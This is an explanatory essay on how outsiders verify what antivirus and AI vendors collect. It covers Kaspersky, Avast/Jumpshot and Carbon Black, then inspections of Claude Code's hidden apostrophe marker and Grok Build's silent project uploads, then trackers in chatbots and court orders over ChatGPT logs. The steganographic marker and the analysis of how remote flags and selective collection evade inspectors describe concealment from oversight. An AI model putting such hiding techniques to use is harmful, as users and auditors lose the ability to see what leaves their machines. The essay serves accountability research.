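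This offer grew into Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative. The company opened review centres, starting with Zurich in 2018, where governments and business customers can read its source code and detection rules. It moved the processing of threat data from many countries, including the United States, to Switzerland. Outside auditors examined how it develops and releases updates and how it secures its data. These measures address several of the claims that make up the promise of "safety only", including what the software does, what its target list holds and who can read the data.

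In June 2024, the US Department of Commerce banned Kaspersky's products anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited new sales from July 20 and, from September 29, all updates and the operation of Kaspersky's cloud network in the United States. It acknowledged that the North American data was on Swiss servers, but counted this as one of the foreign interests that gave the Bureau authority over the products.

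The bureau's main objection was jurisdiction. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services when they ask, which the company did not dispute. Kaspersky proposed changes to its US operations and staffing, but the bureau found that employees in Russia would still have access to the systems. Moving a server to another country changes which police can seize it, but an employee who can log in from Moscow can still reach the data.

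Updates were also a problem, because a government reviewer in Zurich can read the code as it stands that day, but the company's threat indicators can change daily. The bureau also noted that Kaspersky's leaders could rewrite its internal data policies at will. The transparency measures did little to address who can change the system, which was the bureau's main concern.

The bureau also described misuse that would involve no malicious code, so even a complete review of the source code would not reveal it. Kaspersky's normal telemetry shows which devices run which software, so the company could give attackers a list of vulnerable machines. It could also withhold a new signature from chosen customers, leaving them exposed.

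However, the bureau did not say that Kaspersky had done any of this. Its test was whether Russia could use the software to cause harm, and it rejected the technical proposals partly because none was "completely effective". It is hard to see how a company run from Moscow could have passed that test. The bureau put its detailed reply in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge whether Kaspersky's proposals were weak or the standard was impossible to meet. The case is therefore little help in judging whether source-code review catches misuse. It does show that evidence about what software does now may not satisfy a government worried about what the company could later be forced to do. Customers outside the United States could reason the same way about American AI companies.

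### Avast sold what its malware check collected

The clearest case of protective software being used for another purpose is Avast, a Czech antivirus company that claimed more than 435 million monthly users. Its browser extension warned people about dangerous websites. The extension sent the address of each page they loaded to Avast's server, which checked it and returned the result.

In October 2019, the security researcher Palant examined this traffic with an ordinary browser's developer tools. *Avast Online Security and Avast Secure Browser are spying on you* (Palant, 2019) reports that, for every page visited, the extension sent the full address, the title, the previous page, how the user had reached the new page and, in some installations, a persistent identifier. It sent another request whenever the user switched tabs. The data was enough to reconstruct how long someone spent on each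 page and what they clicked next.

Palant argued that a malware check did not need all this data. Google's Safe Browsing, which Firefox uses, downloads a list of bad sites and checks addresses against it on the user's machine. If an address matches, the browser requests confirmation from the server but sends only partial information derived from the address. Palant had also examined similar extensions from other antivirus makers, which consulted the antivirus program on the same computer.

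This showed that Avast collected more than it needed, but not what it did with the data. The privacy policy mentioned "third party trend analytics" without naming anyone. Five weeks later, Palant's *Mozilla removes Avast extensions from their add-on store, what will Google do* (2019) linked the extensions to Jumpshot, a company Avast owned that sold insights into people's browsing. Jumpshot's marketing described the kind of data that the extensions collected. In January 2020, a joint investigation by the technology site Motherboard and PCMag proved the link, using leaked contracts, a product handbook and a sample of the data (*The Cost of Avast's Free Antivirus*, PCMag, 2020).

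According to the 2024 *Complaint* from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, Avast bought Jumpshot, then a rival antivirus company, in 2013 and turned it into an analytics business in early 2014. From then until January 2020, Jumpshot sold browsing data to more than 100 customers and took in tens of millions of dollars. It never deleted any of the data, and by the end it held over eight petabytes, or roughly 80 megabytes for each of the 100 million devices it advertised having data from.

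Jumpshot's customers included consulting firms, investment companies and data brokers. LiveRamp, which matches identities across databases, had a worldwide licence from May 2017 to April 2019. Lotame, a data company, could merge the records with its own and license the result in return for giving Jumpshot a share of the revenue. The advertising group Omnicom bought every click made by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries for about $2 million a year. The FTC dates that contract to December 2017, but PCMag dates it to December 2018 and describes a three-year deal covering 14 markets for $6.5 million.

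Avast said that the data was anonymous and aggregated. It did try to strip out names and email addresses, but each record in most of the feeds still carried a permanent device identifier and an exact time. PCMag explained how these details could identify someone. If the data shows that device 123 added a certain iPad to an Amazon basket at 12:03:05 on December 1, Amazon knows which customer did that and can attach a name to everything else the device did on other sites. A hypothetical shop with 600,000 basket additions a day would have about seven a second, and the product name would usually single out one of them. Motherboard found times recorded to the millisecond. At that precision, the chance that another customer of the hypothetical shop acted at the same moment is below 1%.

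Jumpshot's contracts did little to stop buyers from re-identifying people. Some did not forbid it, and the FTC alleges that Jumpshot never audited compliance with those that did. Customers who paid for premium versions of Avast's software also had their data sold. In 2019, Avast asked some users to agree to the collection and sale of de-identified data, and fewer than half did.

Several controls, one after another, ended the sales. Mozilla, Google and Opera removed the extensions from their stores within weeks of Palant's reports. Outsiders could check compliance with Google's store rule, which let an extension collect browsing activity only as far as a prominently described feature required it. But Avast continued to collect the same kind of data through its antivirus program, where the browser stores had no control. Avast closed Jumpshot on January 30, 2020, three days after the press investigation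 and after the FTC had issued a formal demand for information. It's impossible to say which of the two led Avast to close it.

In February 2024, the FTC announced a settlement under which Avast would pay $16.5 million, which may be less than Jumpshot earned. Avast neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the leaked contracts independently support the central one. The Czech Office for Personal Data Protection separately fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €13.9 million, and rejected its appeal. Its *Decision* concerned the browsing histories of around 100 million users.

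The FTC's *Decision*, which contains the final order, shows what a regulator considers good evidence. For each product, Avast must record who decided to collect browsing data, for what purpose, how long it will keep the data, and which controls restrict the data to that purpose. An outside assessor must test the privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and no finding may rest mainly on what Avast's managers assert. Avast also had to delete Jumpshot's data and any models built from it, but the evidence of deletion is largely a signed statement that Avast had to make under penalty of perjury.

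The order's central ban covers only selling or disclosing browsing data for advertising. It doesn't seem to cover one use in the complaint, an investment firm buying data about a company it might invest in. The order also forbids Avast to misrepresent why it collects data, which would apply if Avast hid such a sale.

### Carbon Black and the files nobody had seen before

A 2017 dispute concerned how Carbon Black, an American maker of EDR software, handled its customers' files. It involved no sale and no bad faith by the vendor. For each new file on a customer's machine, the company's product, Cb Response, computed a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without revealing its contents. If Carbon Black's cloud didn't recognise the hash, the product could upload the file and then pass it to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal's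 paying customers can download files that other people submit.

The security firm DirectDefense (2017) called Carbon Black the "world's largest pay-for-play data exfiltration botnet" after searching VirusTotal for files that had come through the product. The firm found cloud account keys, internal passwords, customer data and proprietary software from large financial, social media and streaming companies.

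Carbon Black replied that sharing with VirusTotal was optional and off by default. SecurityWeek's *Dubious Report Highlights Known Risks of Cloud-Based Multiscanners* quoted the warning customers saw before turning it on. Critics noted that DirectDefense was a partner of Cylance, a Carbon Black competitor, and had not contacted Carbon Black before publishing. Krebs on Security's *Beware of Security by Press Release* (2017) quoted one critic as saying that dozens of other vendors submitted whole files to VirusTotal, some without their customers' knowledge.

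Much of this criticism was fair, but the keys had still been exposed. DirectDefense accepted in *Feature or Flaw, the Risk Still Exists* that the setting was off by default, but said that Carbon Black's own staff had advised customers to turn it on during installation. If so, the default did little to protect customers who followed that advice. A week later, Carbon Black's internal review found a separate bug. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that on some Macs the product mistook ordinary Word, PDF and text files for programs and sent them to VirusTotal. This affected a small share of customers, all of whom had turned the sharing on. The bug was about three months old, and nobody outside the company seems to have reported it.

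The scanner uploaded files whose hashes were not in its database. A program that thousands of companies use is already there, so the scanner only needs to send its hash. A company that writes its own software produces new programs every day, none of them in the database, and DirectDefense identified developers' computers as the greatest risk. A detector that collects unfamiliar files will therefore tend to collect a customer's most private work. AI monitoring that flags unusual sessions could likewise collect the private work of a security researcher or a company building something new.

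Unlike Avast's users, Carbon Black's customers could see the setting and switch it off. Carbon Black could also give customers affected by the bug a list of every file it had uploaded. The list would not show who had downloaded the files from VirusTotal, but customers could use it to work out which passwords to change. An AI company could give each customer a similar list of the sessions that the company's staff had opened.

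### Apple's app-launch checks and the limits of traffic tests

On November 12, 2020, Mac users around the world had trouble opening programs. Their computers were trying to check with an Apple server that each developer's certificate was still valid, and the server was overloaded. The check lets Apple block programs from a developer whose certificate it has revoked, for example because the developer distributed malware. Few users knew about the check before the server failed.

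Some users concluded that Apple was recording every program they opened. Developers who examined the traffic found that each request identified the certificate of the program's developer, not the program itself. The certificate reveals less when a developer has many programs, but it effectively identifies the program when the developer has only one. The requests were also unencrypted, so anyone on the network could read them.

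Apple said that it had never combined the checks with information about users or their devices. It promised to stop logging the internet addresses the requests came from and to remove those it had collected. Within a year, it would also encrypt the checks, make them less vulnerable to server failures and let users opt out. Outsiders can test for encryption and look for an opt-out setting, but only Apple can see whether its servers still log addresses. (The company's later plan for scanning private photos on phones raised a harder question, about who controls the target list.)

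Laboratory tests can only partly check what antivirus products send to their makers and what happens to it there. In 2014, AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, compared what different products sent. It gave the makers a questionnaire, read their licence agreements and monitored the network traffic. It found large differences in how much the products sent. But encryption hid part of the traffic, and the laboratory had to rely on the makers' answers for anything that happened on the servers.

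Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold Avast users' browsing data. A traffic test could have shown that Avast received the addresses of the pages people visited, but not that Jumpshot sold them, because Avast used the same request to check for malware and to supply Jumpshot. Traffic tests are best at showing that a product collects more data than its function requires.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

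Palant could tell that Avast collected too much because a malware check does not need tab numbers. The same reasoning does not work for a hosted AI agent, because its model needs the whole session to reply. Capturing the traffic from AI coding tools can reveal unexpected additional data, but the most sensitive data is sent for a legitimate reason.

The methods that let antivirus makers collect less data are also hard to apply to AI agents. A malicious file is often identical on thousands of machines, so a hash is enough to recognise it. Agent sessions are nearly all different, and someone asking for a network scanner may be an intruder or the network's administrator, so the monitoring software has to read the session to tell which. It could do this on the customer's systems and upload only the result, but that requires a different design.

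Kaspersky could at least point to rivals who had reverse-engineered its signatures, which was possible because the signatures were on customers' computers. AI companies keep most of their classifiers, and the instructions and thresholds that control them, on their own servers, so outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

People also agree more about what malware is than about what counts as misuse of AI. Antivirus makers argue over borderline cases such as adware, but an entry for a competitor's product or a political group would look out of place in a list of malware signatures. Such an entry would stand out less among AI safety categories, which already cover extremism, influence campaigns and the copying of models.

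AI customers have more control than antivirus customers over what the vendor's software can read. Antivirus software can read everything on a computer, while a hosted agent receives only what the user or the agent's own actions send it. A company can keep its most secret projects away from the agent, or run it on a separate machine with access to a single repository. It can't easily exclude large parts of the disk from antivirus scans, since an intruder would hide there.

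The investigation of Avast relied first on a browser's developer tools, and later on leaked contracts and a regulator's legal demands. If an AI company misused its safety logs on its own servers, developer tools would probably reveal nothing, so investigators would need insiders or legal powers from the start. Outsiders can still examine the software that runs on the customer's own computer.

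## What outside inspection of AI agents has found

Anyone who installs a coding agent can take apart the program that runs on their computer, or record what it sends to the company. In the summer of 2026, independent researchers did this with Anthropic's Claude Code and with Grok Build, the coding agent of Elon Musk's company xAI. Both programs contained code to send information without users' knowledge.

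### Reading the code and recording the traffic

Companies rarely publish a program as their engineers wrote it. Anthropic minifies Claude Code before release, which means a tool removes comments and shortens names, so a function once named for its purpose might become `Crt`. The logic stays the same. A reader can search the file for web addresses or other fixed text, find the function that uses them and work out what it does in each case. Others can then check the reader's conclusions. The company signs its releases, and people can compare hashes of the file to confirm that they are all reading the same one.

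Recording traffic takes more preparation, because agents encrypt what they send. The inspector sets up a proxy, a program that relays traffic, and tells the computer to trust security certificates that the proxy issues. The proxy can then decrypt the agent's requests, save a copy, and encrypt them again before forwarding them to the company. An agent can prevent this by accepting only its maker's own certificate, but Grok Build did not. To find out which files leave the machine, the inspector adds to each file a made-up string that exists nowhere else. If that string appears in the saved traffic, the agent sent the contents of that file.

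Reading the code can show how a program would behave under conditions that the inspector's own computer doesn't meet, such as a foreign time zone, but it can't show that a function ever ran. A recording shows what the program did, though only on one computer on one day.

### The apostrophe in Claude Code

Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo reverse-engineered version 2.1.196 and found a function that could change the apostrophe and hyphens in that sentence.

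The function altered the sentence only if the user had set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which controls where the program sends its requests, to an address other than Anthropic's. Businesses use this setting to route requests through an internal gateway, and resellers use it to route customers' requests through their own. If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the function wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It chose the apostrophe based on whether the gateway's address was on a list of domains and whether it contained a keyword associated with a Chinese AI laboratory, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot".

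| Apostrophe in "Today's" | Address on the domain list | Laboratory keyword in the address |
|---|---|---|
| ' (ordinary straight apostrophe) | No | No |
| ’ (curly closing quotation mark) | Yes | No |
| ʼ (modifier letter apostrophe) | No | Yes |
| ʹ (modifier letter prime) | Yes | Yes |

Four apostrophes and two date separators give

$$4 \times 2 = 8 = 2^3$$

combinations, so the sentence carried three bits of information, one for each yes-or-no check. In many fonts, the four apostrophes look nearly identical. Suppose an American company built a gateway for comparing models and named it deepseek-test.example.com. Its developers' requests would have carried the third apostrophe and ordinary hyphens, although none of them was in China or reselling anything.

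The program stored the domains and keywords in encoded form. It XORed each character's numeric code with 91, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The letter d has the code 100, which becomes 63, the code for a question mark, and applying 91 again gives back 100. A search of the file for "deepseek" would find nothing, but the key was visible to anyone who found the function. The decoded list had 11 keywords. Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* puts the number of domains at about 147. These included Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, many resellers' gateways, and the bare entry "cn", which matched every address ending in .cn.

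The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the discovery to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, who traced the check to version 2.1.91, released on April 2, 2026. The release notes did not mention the check. A separate analysis, described in *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026), found the same mechanism in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, then confirmed the check and called it an experiment, launched in March, to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, or model copying. Shihipar wrote that the company had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check, and that the next day's release would do so.

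Thereallo accepts that Anthropic has a reason to look for resellers and copiers, but argues that it could have used a documented telemetry field and put the change in the release notes. However, a reseller's gateway handles the whole request and could delete a telemetry field without affecting the answer, whereas it has to forward the prompt. The marker therefore probably worked better than an open field while it was secret. Thereallo also points out that a serious adversary could evade the marker by changing the hostname or time zone, or by patching the program, so it would mostly flag developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. Anthropic could also have disclosed that it checked for unauthorised gateways without publishing the domains or the encoding.

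The hidden marker led to wider suspicion of Claude Code. Alibaba banned the program, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026). China warned users about alleged backdoor vulnerabilities, according to Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). "Backdoor" overstates what the researchers found. The security company Penligent notes that Claude Code has had real flaws that let attackers run code, but that these were unrelated to the marker, which only sent information.

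Reading the code showed what the program would send and when. Thereallo could only guess that Anthropic's servers decoded the marker, and Shihipar's explanation doesn't cover what happened if they did, such as whether Anthropic banned the account or how long it kept the result. Malwarebytes reported that, as of July 7, Anthropic had not published a detailed explanation.

### Grok Build and the file it was told not to open

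The evidence in the Grok Build case is mainly recorded traffic. For *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) ran version 0.2.93 through a proxy in July 2026. The test used a throwaway project in which each file contained a unique marker and one file held fake passwords.

When the agent read the password file for a task, it sent the contents to the model unmasked. Other hosted agents could do the same. The program also packed the contents into an archive and uploaded it to a separate storage address. This second channel carried far more than the agent had read.

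In the largest test, the researcher used a 12 GB project of random files that the agent never read. The requests to the model totaled 192 KB. Over the same session, the program uploaded 5.10 GiB to storage, about 27,800 times as much, and was still uploading when the researcher stopped recording. The model can't have needed those files, because 192 KB is far too little to contain them.

The amount of data uploaded doesn't show which files it contains, so the researcher planted a marker in a file in a real project and told the agent to reply "OK" without reading or opening any files. The program uploaded the project anyway, as a bundle from which the version-control software git can rebuild every tracked file and its history. The researcher rebuilt the project from the captured upload and found the marker in the file. The same test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

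Grok Build had a setting labelled "Improve the model" that controlled whether xAI could train on the user's data. Turning it off did not stop the data from leaving the computer, though a user might expect it to. When the researcher turned it off, the program still uploaded the whole project, and the server's reply to the program still listed uploads as enabled.

The researcher was unusually candid in the write-up about the limits of the work. They did not prove that xAI trained on the code, that a 12 GB upload would ever finish, or that no setting could prevent uploads. They kept the log only for the largest of four size tests. They looked for a mention of the uploads in the installation script and quick-start guide, but not in all of xAI's documentation. They did not test files that a developer tells git to ignore, or passwords in the format of real access keys, which the program might have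 filtered.

The inspectors also retracted their earlier conclusion that the large uploads were failing. They had inferred this from a tool that showed less than 1 MB leaving the machine, but the tool measured only the main process's network use. A second process was doing the uploading, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage servers. An inspector who stopped after an earlier control test might also have cleared the program, because the unread file's marker was absent from the requests to the model. A marker found in the traffic is strong evidence that the program sent it, but its absence may only mean that the inspector recorded the wrong channel.

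Others soon repeated the work. One commenter confirmed by hash that they had the same program and found 339 queued project uploads in its local log. In one session the "project" was the user's entire home directory. The commenter also found a local setting that did block the uploads.

### The explanation, the deletion and the published code

The uploads stopped within days, without anyone installing an update. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that xAI had turned them off with a remote feature flag, a setting that the program fetches from the company's server. The upload code remained in later versions of the program. xAI also added a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that the command controlled what the company kept, not what the program sent.

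Nobody has established a safety purpose for the uploads. Musk said retaining some data helped with debugging. The Pragmatic Engineer found this explanation implausible for passwords and years of project history, and pointed out that Cursor, another coding tool owned by SpaceX, prepares its index of a customer's code on the customer's machine and doesn't store the code on its servers. Debugging may still have been the motive, since engineers often collect more data than they need because it is convenient. A recording of the traffic would look the same whether the motive was to collect training data, debug or search for abuse.

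Musk promised that all previously uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company also said it retained no code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* listed what remained unknown: how many users and versions the uploads affected, how long the company had stored the data, whether anyone had opened it, and how customers could verify its deletion.

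On July 15 the company published Grok Build's source code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines and used a coding agent, Claude Code, to help search them. He found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now only returned an error. The published code is better evidence than a promise, because outsiders can see what it would do. But the company released it without its history, so nobody could use it to find out who had added the uploads or why. Publication also doesn't prove that the company used that code to build the program people download. Outsiders could confirm this if compiling the source gave them an identical file.

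### Settings that the company can change remotely

Claude Code also has remote settings. Outsiders got an unusually clear view of them on March 31, 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the program's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a file meant for internal debugging. The file was a source map, which links minified code back to the original, and AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) explains that it contained the complete original source, including comments.

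*What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed*, an unsigned analysis, describes a permanent device identifier in a file on the user's computer. It also describes analytics events and feature flags with names that begin with "tengu", Anthropic's internal name for the project, and reports bugs that kept the telemetry switches from working fully on Windows. vijaychauhanseo had already taken apart version 2.1.85 without the original source, and reported more than 100 types of telemetry event and a remote kill switch in *I reverse engineered Claude Code*. Both are weaker sources than the Grok Build analysis, which came with recordings and hashes.

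Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that the released code also appeared to scan prompts for signs of frustration. Finding out when a product annoys people is product research, which a company might well want to do. The code is a small example of a scanner that looks for something unrelated to abuse while running in the same program as the safety checks.

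If LegitMichel777's dating is right, even someone who had read every line of the March release would have missed the hidden apostrophe, because the first version to include it came out two days later. (Shihipar's recollection that the experiment began in March leaves some doubt about this.) An inspection of one version is out of date as soon as the company ships the next, and with remote settings the behaviour can change without a new version. What a program sends depends on the program $P$, the user's input $x$ and the current remote settings $s$:

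$$\text{traffic} = P(x, s).$$

A hash confirms that two people have the same $P$, but it doesn't cover $s$, which the company can change overnight or set differently for different accounts. After xAI turned off the flag, someone who repeated cereblab's test with exactly the same program would have recorded no upload and might have concluded that the original report was wrong.

Selective use is harder still to catch. Suppose a company turned on an extra upload for a randomly chosen 0.1% of accounts, and 100 independent inspectors each tested one account. The chance that at least one of them would see it is

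$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

With 1,000 inspectors, the chance would rise to about 63%. These invented figures assume that the company chooses accounts at random. If it chose them by employer or country, 1,000 inspectors outside the chosen group would not detect the collection. Hidden collection from everyone, as in Grok Build, is the easiest to discover.

Reading the code helps because a switched-off function is still in the file. An inspector who finds upload code behind a flag knows that the company could activate it, even if a recording shows no uploads. Reading the code helps less when the server sends new instructions rather than just switching existing functions on or off. Organisations that use Claude Code also have to keep track of several layers of settings. Barclay (2026), in *PolicyHelpers Are a Little Too Helpful*, found that when the program looks for the policies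 an organisation enforces on its employees, it reads remotely managed settings before those installed on the machine.

A company can make its program easier to inspect by letting users freeze the remote settings. Anthropic's release notes describe an option that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags without turning off telemetry, so every flag keeps its built-in value. If two inspectors use this option with the same version and get different results, they can rule out different flags as the cause. Malwarebytes advises developers in sensitive workplaces to record the version and hash of each AI program, review updates before installing them and capture full requests in a test environment. Few individual developers will do this, but a large customer could repeat a planted-marker test after every update.

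### Trackers in nine chatbots

The most systematic inspection so far looked at consumer chatbots. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* is a September 2026 manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, most of them at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid. It covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The researchers investigated which outside companies receive data from these services and whether the data reveals what people talked about.

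*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the tests the team ran in Spain in May 2026. The researchers recorded web traffic with a browser's developer tools, used a specially prepared Android phone for the eight services that have an app, and read the apps' code. They posed as a user asking about a medical condition and varied whether this user accepted cookies, had a free or paid account, and shared the conversation. They tested each combination once, because trial runs had given the same result every time.

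Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers traced the traffic to 44 outside organisations. They counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's advertising and analytics services as outside companies even in those firms' own chatbots, which may make some services look more exposed than they would under a stricter definition. More seriously, six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on material from the conversation, such as its web address, its title, the user's prompt or a screenshot. The same request often carried an identifier that could link the conversation to a person.

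By default, anyone with the link could open a Grok conversation, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, so the link could reveal as much as the text. The researchers also planted test links inside Grok conversations, and over the following hours and days these received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. The visits show that software had extracted the links, but they don't identify who ran it. Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, reports that the researchers have no evidence that the companies receiving the data read the conversations.

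That gap drew criticism when the team published early results in May. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner argued that the presentation was more dramatic than the evidence, since a leaked address could give access to a conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The criticism is fair for ChatGPT and Claude, whose conversations are private unless the user shares them. A tracker can still learn from the address that a particular person had a conversation at a particular time, though this reveals much less than the contents would.

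*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of chatbot websites, found leaks of conversation titles and users' exact prompts, and concluded that many were unintentional results of how ordinary trackers work. A chatbot summarises the user's first question and uses the summary as the web page's title. A standard analytics script copies the title of every page it runs on. This is harmless on a shopping site, but on a chatbot site it sends the advertiser a line such as "Coping with a new diagnosis". The study could identify the code responsible because it recorded what scripts did inside the browser as well as the traffic.

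Rijo reports that refusing non-essential cookies still left 80.8% of the third-party services active, and Cornelißen adds that paying for a subscription made no clear difference. The study excluded business accounts, so its figures may not apply to a company's coding agents.

Most of these flows are commercial and unrelated to detecting abuse, but a few are protective. Claude's Android app sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection firm. DeepSeek contacted two services that public reports link to device fingerprinting and risk scoring. Device and location data could be used equally well to spot stolen accounts or to track people, and the recording shows only that Claude's app sent such data to a company that detects fraud.

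### When the company's own server passes the data on

The IMDEA researchers could see a tracker when the user's browser contacted it directly. Increasingly, the browser instead sends the data to the AI company, whose server forwards it to the advertiser. LeakyLM, the site where the team published its early results, describes such an arrangement at Claude for users who accept all cookies. A configuration file that the browser loaded from Anthropic's domain listed eleven analytics and advertising platforms to which Anthropic's servers were set to forward events, including those of Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. The configuration also blocked conversation titles from being forwarded. When the researchers refused the cookies, they saw no sign of the forwarding.

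The researchers inferred that Anthropic was relaying events to Facebook because of a file that Anthropic sent to the browser. They did not observe any such transfer. If the company had kept the file on its server, they would have recorded only a request to Anthropic, as anyone using Claude would expect. Grok used a similar relay to send conversation titles and addresses to Meta and TikTok, and that evidence also came from settings visible in the browser.

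Outside inspection can prove that a program collected something and sent it, as it did for the apostrophe, the git bundle and the chat titles. It can catch a company whose program takes more than the company admits, and the risk of being caught probably discourages others. But inspectors can't see what happens to the data on the company's servers, where almost all safety monitoring takes place. Cereblab could show that a forbidden file reached xAI's storage, but a recording made on the researcher's laptop can't show that xAI has deleted it.

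## What courts and police have done with AI companies' logs

A judge can order an AI company to search its servers, hand over the records it finds and keep records it would otherwise have deleted. Police can obtain the same records with a warrant, and companies sometimes give them to police without being asked. Most known cases involve chatbot conversations, but the broadest order so far also covered OpenAI's API, which many agents use to access their models.

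### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its journalism, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to see users' chats, including deleted ones. According to CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely*, they argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to get paywalled articles, and that OpenAI's routine deletion might already have destroyed evidence.

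On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI soon asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused. According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the law firm Duane Morris, the court thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI or to rule out bias in the surviving chats.

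The worry that users' deletions bias the logs is reasonable. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 chats contain copied news articles, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Then 50 chats with copied articles and 8,910 others remain, and the measured rate of copying falls from 1% to about 0.56%.

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it. The company said it could no longer honour its promise to let users decide whether it kept their conversations.

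OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the preservation order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers using ZDR endpoints. OpenAI did store Enterprise chats, but the judge clarified on May 27 that the order excluded them. A different judge could include them in a future order. The ZDR customers had more durable protection because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and so had nothing to preserve.

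The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the court approved the agreement on October 9. But as of late October, OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone in July, could still have been stored months later.

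### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) puts their first demand at 1.4 billion conversations, while The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) puts it at 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it drew at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks.

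OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. It argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones out of 20 million. It offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and provide only the matches and general statistics on how people used ChatGPT. The Times refused, understandably, since a search run by OpenAI would find only the copying that OpenAI's method recognised. The Times' lawyers pointed out that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million private chats in an unrelated case.

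Judge Wang sided with the publishers and later refused to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the judge found the anonymised chats relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate. OpenAI had to remove names, passwords and similar details, and the Times could not make the chats public.

The publishers soon wanted to know whether OpenAI could recover deleted logs, and they asked the court to make Microsoft produce logs from its Copilot assistant, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 they asked a judge to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. By November 2026, the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million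 works, and both sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

The accusation about search tools is unproven, but it matters for verification. A tool that finds newspaper passages in people's conversations could look for almost anything else, and outsiders may learn of it only if someone sues. Lawsuits are an unreliable way to find out, because the parties in a copyright case have little reason to ask whether a company's strategy team reads its safety logs.

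### Warrants that begin with a prompt

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) described a federal search warrant that a court in Maine had just unsealed. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of a dark-web site for child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies.

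The investigators took those prompts to OpenAI and asked for the person's other conversations, the names and addresses on the relevant accounts, and any payment data (Pfefferkorn, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, 2025). OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. In it, Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, says he expects many more such warrants.

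In this case, police started with a piece of text and asked who had written it, whereas they usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's records. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this a reverse search. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, considers this warrant properly narrow. It specified two unusual prompts and the long replies to them, so it was very unlikely to identify the wrong account. A warrant for everyone who had asked how to wash off tear gas would be too broad, because it would cover protesters, nurses and novelists.

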